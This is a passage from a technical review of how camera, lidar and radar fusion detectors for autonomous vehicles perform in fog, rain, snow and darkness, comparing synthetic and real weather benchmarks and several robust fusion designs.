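| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

In full darkness and fog at level 0.5, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 m, the detector with the best clear-weather score was the only one to fail, and the detector with the worst clear-weather score did best.

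Such reversals were rare, however. Faster R-CNN passed where YOLO11s failed in only 28 settings, while YOLO11s passed where Faster R-CNN failed in 769. YOLO11s failed the dark, foggy setting by just 0.007. The clear score was therefore a good guide to how many settings a detector would pass but not to which ones, and an operator that often drives in fog at night needs to know about the 28 exceptions.

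Li and colleagues call the line between passing and failing settings a detector's *capability boundary*. For two kinds of weather, it is a curve on a plot with one kind on each axis. With darkness at 0.875, for example, YOLO11s scored 0.668 at a fog level of 0.375 and 0.643 at 0.5, so its boundary is at about 0.47.

Finding the boundary for three kinds of weather by brute force takes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 tests. The team's method, ALONSO, chooses the tests one at a time. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the F1 at each untested setting from the results nearby, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. This gives a probability $p_z$ that the detector will pass setting $z$. The total uncertainty is

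$$U = \sum_z p_z(1-p_z)$$

A setting adds most to $U$ when $p_z$ is 0.5, and nothing when the outcome is certain. ALONSO runs the test with the largest expected reduction in $U$, including any uncertainty the result would remove at neighbouring settings. For example, after seven tests of YOLO11s in fog and darkness, ALONSO's model predicted an F1 of 0.658 for one setting, with a standard deviation of 0.078. That meant a 54% chance of passing. ALONSO tested the setting, and YOLO11s failed with an F1 of 0.643.

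For three kinds of weather, the method stopped after an average of 69 tests. In 188 of 190 runs, it misjudged at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones. In the other two runs, Faster R-CNN failed in only six or thirteen settings, and the method missed one of them each time. A small region of failure is easy to miss and could still be dangerous.

Boundaries don't transfer well. When Li and colleagues used one detector's boundary to judge another, 34.5% of the answers were wrong, compared with 0.95% when they used the detector's own boundary. They also predicted boundaries for new images from drives they had already studied. After four tests on each image, 82% of the predictions were right, but 16% of the settings in which the detector failed were still wrongly classed as passes. They leave open whether the boundaries hold in natural weather on new routes.

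A simpler safeguard is to report the worst case next to the average. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that estimate one quantity, such as tyre temperature, from other sensor readings. It reports the lowest severity at which any fault makes a model no better than always guessing the average of its training data. Every model tested reached that point for at least one fault.

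For a fusion detector, the natural equivalent is the lowest severity at which it does worse than a detector using only its best sensor. In the simulated snow test by Zhang, Wang and Zuo, BEVFusion reached that point at severity 3 of 5. Its average over all five severities was still higher than the lidar-only detector's, 28.8 against 27.9, so someone who saw only the averages would conclude that fusion helps in snow.

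The choice of corruptions also matters. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, compares how 23 corruptions affect the same models. The performance losses from two corruptions had a correlation of at least 0.8 in only 8 of the 253 possible pairs. If driving models behave similarly, adding or removing a few corruptions could change which model ranks first.

### Faults that happen together

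Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults into five categories by cause. The examples below show how differently they can affect a fusion network:

| Category | Example | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | an ageing laser | lidar data with a shorter range |
| Environmental | fog | weaker camera and lidar data at the same moment |
| Calibration | vibration turns the lidar slightly | clear data from both sensors that disagree |
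| Software | a delayed lidar frame | an out-of-date position |
| Synergistic | a misaligned lidar in fog | data that disagree, with little detail to reconcile them |

Fusion methods often assume that faults in different sensors are independent. This is reasonable when low sun blinds the camera while the radar keeps working, but wrong for fog, which can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time. Suppose each of them misses a pedestrian 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the pedestrian 1% of the time. If the same thick patches of fog cause all the misses, both miss the pedestrian 10% of the time.

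MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench cover part of this problem, but neither tests a misaligned sensor in fog. That combination is realistic, because a car with a slightly loose lidar will eventually drive through fog.

The software that Possenti and colleagues released doesn't fully solve this either. It has 94 fault routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Nine imitate combined faults, but the software processes each sensor's data separately and applies at most one routine to a frame. A user could schedule fog for all three sensors at once but would have to match its strength across them by hand. The team has not calibrated the severity levels against real damaged sensors, and it advises treating results as evidence of sensitivity rather than as safety figures.

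The software is better than tests that damage each frame at random, because its faults can last. A crack or a patch of dirt stays in the same place from frame to frame, while fog varies. Persistent faults matter for detectors that combine several scans. If each camera image has an independent 20% chance of going missing, the chance of losing ten in a row is about one in ten million, but mud on the lens can easily block hundreds in a row.

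Edited recordings also show vehicles moving as they did in clear weather. Even in the FogDrive simulation, traffic follows the same driving policy throughout, so drivers don't slow down for fog.

One way to account for grip is to judge detection against stopping distance. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether camera detectors recognise a stop sign early enough for the car to stop. It calculates that a car travelling at 30 mph, with a one-second reaction time, needs 25.8 m to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75) and 50.7 m on wet asphalt (0.25). A detector that first recognises the sign from 40 m away therefore leaves enough room to stop on the dry road but not on the wet one, even if rain doesn't affect its accuracy.

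The result is sensitive to the assumed friction coefficient of 0.25, which is low for wet asphalt. With 0.4, the value used in the *VLM-CASE* driving simulation, the car needs 36.7 m to stop and the same detector passes. Vassilev and colleagues worked mostly in simulation and checked their findings only qualitatively on a real vehicle, so their main contribution is the pass criterion.

### Do models rank the same in synthetic and real weather?

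Real recordings are harder to use as a check on a synthetic benchmark because their clear and foggy parts usually differ in traffic and labelling as well as weather. In MAN TruckScenes, for example, all the fog is on highways. Driving the same roads repeatedly in different conditions reduces the problem. Li and colleagues describe CATS-V2V, a dataset with ten drives at each of ten locations in varying weather and light, though the vehicles on the road still change between visits.

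Rankings are easier to compare than losses, because every model faces the same real images. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far. They used camera models that assign a class to every pixel, all trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of ordinary street scenes. They tested each model on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at medium severity, and on ACDC, a set of real images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

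| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | all of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every kind of weather. Even calling them reliable overall seems too strong. Judging by the squared correlations, scores on synthetic corruptions account for 58% of the variation in scores under real conditions for the overall average, and only 12% for fog.

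The frost corruption lays pictures of ice over the image, yet it predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did. This is probably because some models are better than others and score higher on almost any test. The study correlates raw scores instead of drops from clear-weather scores, so it can't separate general quality from robustness to weather. Comparing how well clear-weather and synthetic-weather scores predict scores on ACDC would help check this. If clear-weather scores predict them just as well, the synthetic weather adds nothing to the prediction.

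The poor result for fog may not apply to driving benchmarks. The fog in this test is a hazy texture added without regard to distance. MultiCorrupt and similar benchmarks make distant objects fainter than near ones, as real fog does, so they may predict real performance better.

Even a high correlation between models' losses in synthetic and real fog would not show how large the real losses are. If every model lost exactly twice as many points in real fog as in synthetic fog, the correlation would be 1, but the benchmark would understate the loss in real fog by half.

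Little evidence exists on whether benchmark scores predict how fusion detectors perform in real weather. The lidar-camera detector Focals Conv kept about half of its clear-weather KITTI score in the simulated fog of KITTI-C, but only 5% of it on real fog samples. The lidar detector PointPillars scored higher than Focals Conv in both kinds of fog. The simulation therefore ranked the two detectors correctly but understated how much Focals Conv would lose. The real samples also came from different sensors, which may explain part of the gap.

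Other results differ between simulated and real fog even in whether fusion helps. Adding radar to a lidar detector greatly raised accuracy in simulated fog that didn't degrade the radar data, but not in the real truck recordings. In the thickest simulated fog on nuScenes, BEVFusion outperformed the single-sensor models it was compared with, while Bijelic and colleagues' Fusion SSD did worse than a camera alone in real dense fog. These comparisons involve different detectors and datasets, so they don't prove that the simulations are wrong. But they conflict on whether fusion is worth using in fog, which is one of the main things a fusion benchmark should establish.

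A proper study would need many detectors. MultiCorrupt tested five, and a correlation across only five detectors must exceed about 0.88 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level.

### Checking the weather instead of the ranking

Some teams check whether simulated weather resembles real weather, which is easier than checking whether it predicts accuracy in real weather. *CrowdCC* uses two image statistics for rain and two for snow that separate real bad weather from clear conditions. At each synthetic severity level, these statistics had to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show whether robustness rankings transfer to natural weather.

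*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) checks simulated snow and fog by training networks to recognise real snowy and foggy lidar scans, then testing them on simulated ones. If a network recognises simulated snow as snow, the simulation has captured at least one typical feature of real snow. But that feature could be the scattered points near the sensor, while the detector depends on how many points remain on a distant car.

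*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* compares artificial rain with natural rain, both in its drops and in its effect on a lidar. The researchers measured drop sizes and speeds at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 m artificial rain field and compared them with about 10,000 samples of natural rain. They also compared the lidar's response with its response in real rain. Because the artificial rain varied from place to place even at one setting, they rated whole paths through it. The two paths they preferred were equivalent to natural rain of 11.5 and 8.3 mm per hour, with realism scores of 0.43 and 0.46 out of 1.

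Those seemingly low scores are hard to interpret because the reference for each one is an average of several natural samples, which even a single sample of real rain wouldn't match perfectly.

### Why synthetic tests are still worth running

Researchers can't schedule natural rain or fog, or repeat it at the same strength with the same traffic. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) cites the unpredictability of the weather, and the time and money needed to collect data in it, as reasons to simulate fog in camera and lidar data. The 4,201 weather settings in the KITTI experiment amount to about 31 million edited images, and no fleet could record those scenes on the road with every car in the same place each time.

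Synthetic tests can also isolate causes, which road tests can't. Researchers learned that BEVFusion depends on lidar by removing only the lidar data. Panwar and colleagues had the same scenes with and without fog, so they could separate the effect of clear-weather training from the effect of lost information. They still advise validating any result from their dataset on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

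A failure in a synthetic test is usually more informative than a success. If a detector misses a nearby car in mild simulated fog, engineers have a specific weakness to investigate and can repeat the identical test after a repair. A detector that finds the car may still fail in real fog, which also adds false lidar points, wets the sensor covers and changes from one second to the next.

### What a valid test would need to record

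A test that could predict performance on the road would have to measure several things that most datasets leave out:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The fog's attenuation coefficient, or the rain's rate and drop sizes, along the sensors' line of sight | a nominal setting or a single reading can be far off |
| Every object's position, from a source other than the tested sensors | an object that all the sensors miss should still count as a miss |
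| Each sensor's settings, timing and alignment, and the state of its cover | otherwise a dirty or misaligned sensor looks like an effect of fog |
| Road friction and the car's true motion | they determine how early the car must detect an object |
| Continuous sequences, not selected frames | a gap of three seconds is worse than the same number of scattered misses |
| Each detector's training data | a detector may already have trained on similar weather |
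| Misses and false detections by distance, for every condition | averages hide where a detector fails |

In the most useful experiment, researchers would record one staged scene twice on a closed track, once in natural fog and once on a clear day, with the same vehicles following the same paths. They would then add simulated fog of the same measured density to the clear recording. If a detector scored 80 in clear air, 50 in the natural fog and 65 in the simulated fog, the simulation would have reproduced half of the real drop in score. Repeating this with a few dozen detectors would also show whether they rank in the same order in simulated and natural fog.

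The number of separate encounters also matters. If a detector finds the pedestrian in all 300 independent encounters, the test can rule out a miss rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. Three hundred consecutive frames of one pedestrian dummy in one patch of fog are much closer to a single encounter, because the frames are not independent.

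## What makes fusion hold up in bad weather?

Fusion holds up best when a network can rely less on a sensor as that sensor's data get worse. Many designs do this with a *gate*, a learned part of the network that sets how much weight each type of sensor receives. Clear-weather data offer few examples of when to shift that weight, because the sensors nearly always agree. Most successful designs therefore train on real or simulated bad weather, but at least one has held up in real fog after training only on clear-weather data.

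### Training only in clear weather

The exception is the network by Bijelic and colleagues that lost only 2 points in dense fog. It combines a camera, a gated camera, a lidar and a radar. The network's gate starts from a fixed formula, the local *entropy* of each sensor's data, which measures how much the values vary within a small patch.

The software first projects all the data onto the camera image, with values from 0 to 255. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the entropy is

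$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels with value $i$. A patch of uniform grey has an entropy of 0 bits, and a patch whose 256 pixels all differ has 8 bits. Suppose a patch on the side of a car is spread evenly over 64 grey levels, which gives 6 bits. Fog that leaves 17% of the contrast squeezes those levels into about 11, and the entropy falls to about 3.5 bits. The software enters zeros where lidar returns are missing, so an empty lidar patch has an entropy of 0.

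The network passes the entropy values through a small learned filter and then a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It multiplies each sensor's features by the result. If the multipliers in one patch are 0.9 for the camera and 0.2 for the lidar, the lidar features shrink to a fifth of their size while the camera features hardly change. The network repeats these steps at each of the several layers where the sensors exchange features.

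Low entropy doesn't always mean bad data. A blank wall has low entropy even on a clear day, and falling snow can raise entropy by adding speckle. The network therefore has to learn how to use the entropy values. It could learn some of this from its clear-weather training data, which included night drives, when the camera image loses detail but the lidar data do not.

Bijelic and colleagues also dropped sensor streams at random during training, with a probability of 0.5, and set the entropy of a dropped stream to zero. This technique, *modality dropout*, trains a network to work when any one sensor is missing. If the software drops each stream independently, all four are present in only one in 16 training samples.

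Dropout helped BEVFusion work without lidar, but it prepares a model better for missing data than for misleading data, such as the false lidar points that fog adds. Tao and colleagues point out that a decision made for a whole sensor either lets its damaged data through or throws away its good data as well.

The table shows AP for cars at KITTI's three difficulty levels. The second row is the same network without entropy steering.

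| Network | Clear: easy | Clear: moderate | Clear: hard | Dense fog: easy | Dense fog: moderate | Dense fog: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With entropy steering | 89.84 | 85.57 | 79.46 | 87.68 | 81.49 | 76.69 |
| Without entropy steering | 90.07 | 80.31 | 77.82 | 86.77 | 77.28 | 73.93 |
| Camera only | 85.43 | 75.75 | 67.79 | 87.89 | 78.25 | 74.96 |

In dense fog, the steering added 0.91 points on easy cars, 4.21 on moderate ones and 2.76 on hard ones. Fusion did slightly worse than the camera alone at every difficulty level without steering, but with it, fusion beat the camera on moderate and hard cars and came within a quarter of a point of it on easy ones.

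However, the steering added even more, 5.26 points, for moderate-difficulty cars in clear air. It therefore seems to improve fusion in general, and the results don't show a special benefit in fog. Most of the robustness came from elsewhere, since the network without steering still scored almost 13 points more than Fusion SSD on easy-to-detect cars in dense fog. Either the repeated exchange of features or modality dropout could explain that lead, and the team reports no version trained without dropout that would help separate the two.

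The choice of sensors also helped, because fog has little effect on the radar and the gated camera. A network with only an ordinary camera and a lidar would have had less usable data in fog.

### Describing the weather to the network

Other designs train on data from real bad weather. They use different datasets, tasks and scoring rules, so comparing their scores would mean little. Comparing each design with a version that lacks one part is more useful.

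*CAFuser* (Brödermann, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2024) adjusts fusion to the weather that the camera shows. Its network condenses the camera image into a *condition token*, a list of numbers that represents the weather and light. During training, a second network encodes a sentence describing the same scene, for example as night with light rain, wet ground and a dark sky. The first network learns to produce tokens that match their own scene's sentence better than the sentences of other scenes. On the road, it produces the token from the image alone.

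In the simpler of two versions, the token sets one weight for each of four sensors (camera, lidar, radar and event camera), and the weights add up to 1. The camera's average weight fell from 68% on clear days to 48% on foggy nights. The event camera's weight rose by 10 points, the lidar's by 8 and the radar's by only 2, although fog affects radar least. Because the comparison changes both the weather and the time of day, much of the shift may be a response to darkness.

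In the main version, the token influences an attention step that matches camera features with data from the other sensors in small windows of the image, so the balance between sensors can vary across a scene.

The team trained on MUSES, which has real fog, rain and snow in its training data, and randomly removed each sensor 20% of the time. The main version scored 59.7 on panoptic quality (PQ), which measures from 0 to 100 how well a model finds and outlines the regions of an image. An earlier multi-sensor method scored 53.6. The design still scored 59.3 without condition-aware fusion, so nearly all of the gain came from a better segmentation network.

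Tests of the simpler version also suggest that the exact weights matter little:

| How the network weights its sensors | PQ |
|---|---|
| At random | 58.5 |
| Equally | 59.1 |
| Learned weights, the same in all weather | 59.1 |
| Weights set by the condition token | 59.4 |

Adapting to the weather raised the score by 0.3 to 0.4 points in these tests, which is small enough that repeating the training might change the result. Adding lidar to the camera raised it by 3.0 points. Perhaps the layers after the fusion step had already learned from the bad-weather data how to handle poor sensor data, which would leave little for explicit weighting to improve.

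The quality of the text descriptions used in training also mattered. With only a simple label such as "foggy", the main version scored 59.2, so the token did not help.

### Adding sensors and weighting them by distance

Palladin, Dietze and colleagues (2024), in *SAMFusion*, add a gated camera and a radar to the usual camera and lidar. Lidar points thin out with distance, so the network relies on lidar for nearby objects and increasingly on radar for distant ones. In simplified form, it combines their features as

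$$F = f(d)\,F_{\text{lidar}} + \bigl(1-f(d)\bigr)F_{\text{radar}}, \qquad f(d) = e^{-(d/2\sigma^2)^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\sigma$ is a number that the network learns. If $2\sigma^2$ were 50 m, the lidar's weight would be 78% at 25 m, 37% at 50 m and 8% at 80 m.

This curve doesn't change with the weather, because $\sigma$ is fixed after training. Fog shortens the lidar's useful range, so a single curve for clear air and fog is a compromise. The network can still respond to weather in its attention steps, which compare features from different sensors. It also uses the gated camera to propose where objects might be, so it doesn't depend on lidar to find them first.

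Palladin and colleagues trained their model on 10,046 frames from Bijelic and colleagues' northern European dataset. Only about 5,500 frames in that dataset show clear weather, so at least 4,500 of the training frames must contain bad weather or artificial fog.

The largest gains were for distant pedestrians. At 50 to 80 m, the network's AP was 34.31 in fog and 41.45 in snow, compared with 17.05 and 25.83 for the best of four camera-lidar detectors. For cars at the same distance in fog, it led by only 0.7 points. The test may understate the benefit for cars because it excluded any car with fewer than five lidar points, and extra sensors should help most with those cars.

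A predicted box counted as correct at an IoU of just 0.1 for pedestrians and 0.2 for cars. The scores therefore show whether the network found an object in roughly the right place, but give little information about how precisely it located the object.

The four rival detectors had fewer sensors, so the comparison can't separate better fusion from better equipment. The team's own tests do so for pedestrians at 50 to 80 m, where each row adds something to the row above:

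| Version | AP by day | AP at night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 28.55 | 20.80 |
| Gated camera added | 28.94 | 22.34 |
| Radar and depth-based alignment added | 29.49 | 24.01 |
| Distance weighting added | 35.60 | 26.85 |
| Object proposals from the gated camera added | 40.16 | 27.14 |

In daytime tests, the extra sensors raised AP by less than a point. Weighting lidar and radar by distance added another 6 points, so a useful sensor can apparently contribute very little if the network combines its data badly. But the team reported these tests by time of day, not by weather, so it isn't clear which part of the method produced the gain in fog.

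### Judging the camera point by point

Snow or water on a lens often spoils only part of an image. *RAF* handles this by giving each point in the camera's feature map a reliability value, $R$, between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the features at that point by

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)R$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.2, so features from a useless part of the image shrink to a fifth of their size but don't disappear.

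K-Radar has no labels for the reliability of each pixel, so RAF creates its training targets indirectly. It labels 21 of the 58 recordings as clean, 9 as entirely blocked by snow, rain or fog, and 28 as a mixture. During training, the network learns to give camera features and lidar-radar features from the same place a high similarity score in clean images and a low one in blocked images. Those scores serve as targets for $R$, including in the mixed images, where some points match and others don't. After training, the network estimates $R$ from the camera features alone.

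The team added this camera branch to L4DR, a detector that already fused lidar and 4D radar, and trained it on K-Radar's mixed-weather data. The table gives bird's-eye-view AP for cars, which ignores errors in height.

| Version | AP |
|---|---|
| Lidar and radar only | 77.5 |
| Camera added, no gate | 78.6 |
| Gate trained only to improve detection | 76.4 |
| Gate trained with reliability targets | 80.2 |
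| Reliability targets that allow for slight sensor misalignment | 82.0 |

A gate trained only to improve detection gave worse results than no gate, even though the training data included fog, rain and snow. The same kind of gate helped when it was trained with reliability targets. So this network didn't learn which parts of an image to ignore from bad-weather data alone.

Results by image quality show where the guidance helped:

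| Version | Clean images | Partly blocked | Entirely blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar only | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Camera added, no gate | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

The gate made almost no difference on clean images. On partly blocked images, adding the camera lowered the score slightly without the gate and raised it by almost 4 points with the gate. When the whole image was blocked, RAF matched the lidar-radar detector, which is about the best possible result with a camera that shows nothing. But RAF doesn't rate the lidar or radar, so it has no similar protection against false lidar points.

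### A separate expert for each kind of weather

When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned L4DR, gains in one kind of weather came with losses in others. They concluded that when a model trains on several kinds of weather at once, learning one can interfere with learning another. Their test doesn't prove that ordinary mixed training does much harm, because networks often get worse at earlier tasks when they continue training on a narrower set of data.

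AW-MoE handles bad weather with a *mixture of experts*, a network with several specialised branches. The first layers are the same for all weather. A small classifier then uses the camera image to pick from seven branches, one each for normal weather, overcast skies, fog, rain, sleet, light snow and heavy snow. Each branch has its own layers for extracting features, fusing lidar with 4D radar and predicting bounding boxes.

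The team trained and tested the network on K-Radar. The scores are AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.3, which is low enough that fairly inaccurate boxes count as correct.

| Detector | Normal | Fog | Sleet | Heavy snow | All weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | 77.7 | 88.6 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 78.0 |
| AW-MoE | 84.2 | 95.3 | 72.9 | 64.0 | 83.9 |

The gain in normal weather, 6.5 points, is almost as large as the gain in fog. When the team converted a radar-only detector to the same design, its score in normal weather rose from 37.6 to 64.4. Specialising in bad weather is unlikely to explain these gains. The team also used new data augmentation, which changes or adds to the training scenes, and the comparisons don't include an ordinary single-branch network trained with it. Some of the improvement credited to the experts may therefore come from the augmentation.

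The training order was crucial. K-Radar has few examples of some kinds of weather, so the team first trained one branch on all the data, copied it seven times and then specialised each copy. Without the first stage, the seven experts scored 74.9 overall, less than the single network they were meant to replace. At a stricter IoU of 0.5, they scored slightly higher than the single network, 54.2 to 53.5, but far below the staged version's 61.5. Even if fog and snow favour different settings, a network trained for one can learn a great deal from examples of the other.

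The camera was also more useful for choosing an expert than for finding cars. Adding camera features to the detection branches raised the overall score only from 83.9 to 84.3 and did not change the score in fog.

### Does a gate help if it has seen only clean data?

Underwater robots face a similar problem, because murky water scatters light but hardly affects sonar. *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (Alam, 2026) trained the same camera-sonar gate twice, once on clean images only and once on images at five levels of damage, which combined darkness, loss of colour, murkiness and blur. The sonar data stayed the same.

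The gate gives the camera and the sonar weights that add up to 1. The task was to identify an object in a crop of the camera image, using the full sonar frame as well. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the five classes.

| Model | Clean | Moderate damage | Extreme damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.621 | 0.610 | 0.461 |
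| Sonar only | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Fixed fusion | 0.646 | 0.615 | 0.434 |
| Gate trained on clean images | 0.621 | 0.701 | 0.375 |
| Gate trained on all damage levels | 0.634 | 0.674 | 0.615 |

The clean-trained gate did well under moderate damage, but under extreme damage it scored lower than both fixed fusion and the camera alone. The gate trained on all damage levels kept nearly its full accuracy. Its average weight for sonar rose from 14% on clean images to 41% under extreme damage, although it did not receive the damage level as an input.

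The experiment doesn't show that the gate alone recovered the lost accuracy, because the layers around it, including the final classifier, also trained on damaged images. A classifier trained on the same camera images without sonar might have recovered some of that accuracy, but Alam doesn't report testing one.

The evidence is also a limited guide to road weather. The data came from a 7 by 6 m test pool, and under extreme image damage, the model with the better gate correctly identified only eight objects that the camera-only model had misidentified. The crops came from the true labels, so the models didn't have to find the objects. When Alam ran a full camera detector on the damaged images, its mAP fell from 0.702 to 0.028, which suggests that finding objects would have been the harder task. Only the camera data was damaged, whereas fog affects cameras and lidar at the same time. The result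 supports a general warning about gates trained on clean data, but the size of the effect shouldn't be expected to carry over to cars.

Bijelic and colleagues' network succeeded despite also training only on clean data, perhaps because it had three kinds of help that Alam's clean-trained gate lacked. It received a direct measurement of detail in each patch, trained on both day and night scenes, and regularly had to work without some of its sensors. A gate can apparently learn something useful from clear weather if its training varies sensor quality in other ways. No experiment has yet shown which of the three kinds of help matters most.

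Training on bad weather was not enough for RAF, whose gate hurt performance until it had reliability targets. One difference is that Alam's gate only had to balance two sensors for each object, while RAF's had to rate every part of an image. Alam's training data also included the same object at every level of damage, which makes the effect of the damage much easier to learn. Real recordings almost never show the same object this way.

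### Training on simulated weather

Simulation can easily supply those pairs, along with exact labels for the damage. Tao and colleagues use this approach for a driving network in the CARLA simulator. Their software adds eight kinds of camera fault and five kinds of lidar fault, including mud on the lens, low light, false returns like those from dust, and a blocked wedge of the lidar's view. For each fault, it also produces a map that rates the damage at every point from 0 (undamaged) to 1 (destroyed).

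A camera network and a lidar network each learn to predict high uncertainty where the map shows damage. Tao and colleagues then freeze both networks and train the fusion step, which reduces the influence of uncertain areas and sets an overall balance between the sensors. They report that their system drove better than comparable fusion networks when the camera, the lidar or both were damaged. They tested it on new routes with different fault strengths, but the faults still came from the same software. Few of the faults imitate weather, so the results are better evidence about dirty or broken sensors than about fog.

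The evidence for training on simulated weather is mixed. Training on simulated fog restored most of the performance that Panwar and colleagues' camera detector had lost in the same simulated fog, but it barely helped Bijelic and colleagues' camera detector in real fog.

The two domain-adaptation methods that Bijelic and colleagues tried didn't help that detector either. One adjusted the detector's features, and the other turned clear images into imitation bad-weather images. In dense fog, the adapted detectors scored 87.64 and 87.24 on easy cars, slightly below the unadapted detector's 87.89. The unadapted detector had lost no accuracy in dense fog, so neither method had an obvious loss to repair. Simulated training can help more when a detector loses a lot of accuracy but enough information survives in the sensor data to recover it.

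The details of the simulation matter more for lidar. A network trained on simulated fog that only removes distant points gets no training in rejecting the false points that real fog adds near the sensor. A stronger test would be to train one fusion network on clear data, a second on simulated fog and a third on real fog, then score all three on the same real foggy roads.

Realistic training scenes don't always improve results, either. Lin and colleagues pasted extra cars into their training scenes, taking them either from any weather or only from matching weather. Using only cars from matching weather raised AP over all weather from 82.5 to 83.6. At the stricter IoU of 0.5, however, it lowered AP in fog from 77.7 to 73.4, possibly because there were fewer different cars to paste into foggy scenes.

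### What the remedies cost

Extra sensors must be bought, mounted, cleaned and kept aligned with the others, and small alignment errors can make them less useful. In the RAF tests, matching each lidar-radar feature to the best camera feature in a 5 by 5 window, instead of to a single point, raised AP from 80.2 to 82.0. A 7 by 7 window lowered it to 79.4, probably because it matched features from different places.

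Most of the designs also need more memory or computation:

| Change | Parameters (millions) | Billions of operations per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR to RAF | 55.8 to 126.4 | 140 to 287 | 5.4 to 4.2 |
| L4DR to AW-MoE | 59.7 to 143.5 | 142.7 to 143.4 | 13.9 to 12.4 |

The two teams measured very different speeds for L4DR, so speeds are comparable only within a row. RAF doubles the computation because it processes a camera image that L4DR doesn't use. The gate accounts for less than 1% of the total. AW-MoE needs much more memory for its seven experts but runs only one of them at a time. At the speeds in the first row, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 3.6 m between frames with RAF and 2.8 m with L4DR.

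Sharing one network across sensors can make a fusion model smaller. Brödermann and colleagues process data from all four sensors with one main network plus small adapters for each sensor. Their final model has 77.7 million parameters, while a version with four separate networks has 149 million and scores slightly lower.

Fusion models don't have to lose much accuracy in clear weather to become more robust in bad weather. Entropy steering lowered the score for easy cars in clear air by 0.23 points and raised it for harder ones. AW-MoE and RAF both outperformed L4DR in good conditions. But modality dropout can reduce accuracy a lot in a network that isn't built for it. With dropout, Zhang, Wang and Zuo's standard BEVFusion fell from 66.9 to 56.1 on clean data. SAMFusion also did worse than one camera-lidar detector on cars 50 to 80 m away at night, scoring 44.40 against 49.79, despite using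 two more kinds of sensor.

A more serious risk is that the system misjudges the conditions. Lin and colleagues tested this by choosing experts from the lidar and radar data instead of the camera image. Those data were a poor guide to the weather:

| Weather | Right expert chosen, lidar and radar | AP, lidar and radar | AP, camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 12.0% | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| Fog | 51.9% | 11.4 | 95.3 |
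| Light snow | 2.1% | 64.8 | 90.2 |
| Heavy snow | 58.3% | 63.6 | 64.0 |

Choosing the wrong expert on overcast days lowered AP by less than a point, presumably because the expert for normal weather works just as well. In fog, the system chose the right expert about half the time, yet AP fell from 95.3 to 11.4. The wrong experts may have reported many false cars with high confidence, which would lower overall AP even if the right expert handled the other frames well. The system's experts may also have learned less, because the same errors sent them the wrong training data.

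The camera classifier was right 99% of the time, but K-Radar has only 58 recordings, so the classifier may have learned to recognise particular roads as well as the weather. Unfamiliar roads would be a harder test. The classifier could also mistake a dirty lens for fog or snow. CAFuser has the same weakness because its condition token comes entirely from the camera.

Blending the two most likely experts, instead of using only one, helps somewhat when the weather is hard to classify. On a set of ambiguous scenes, it raised AP from 53.3 to 55.8 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but by only 0.3 points at a threshold of 0.3. Over the full test set it made little difference, and in fog it lowered AP at the 0.5 threshold from 85.7 to 81.5.
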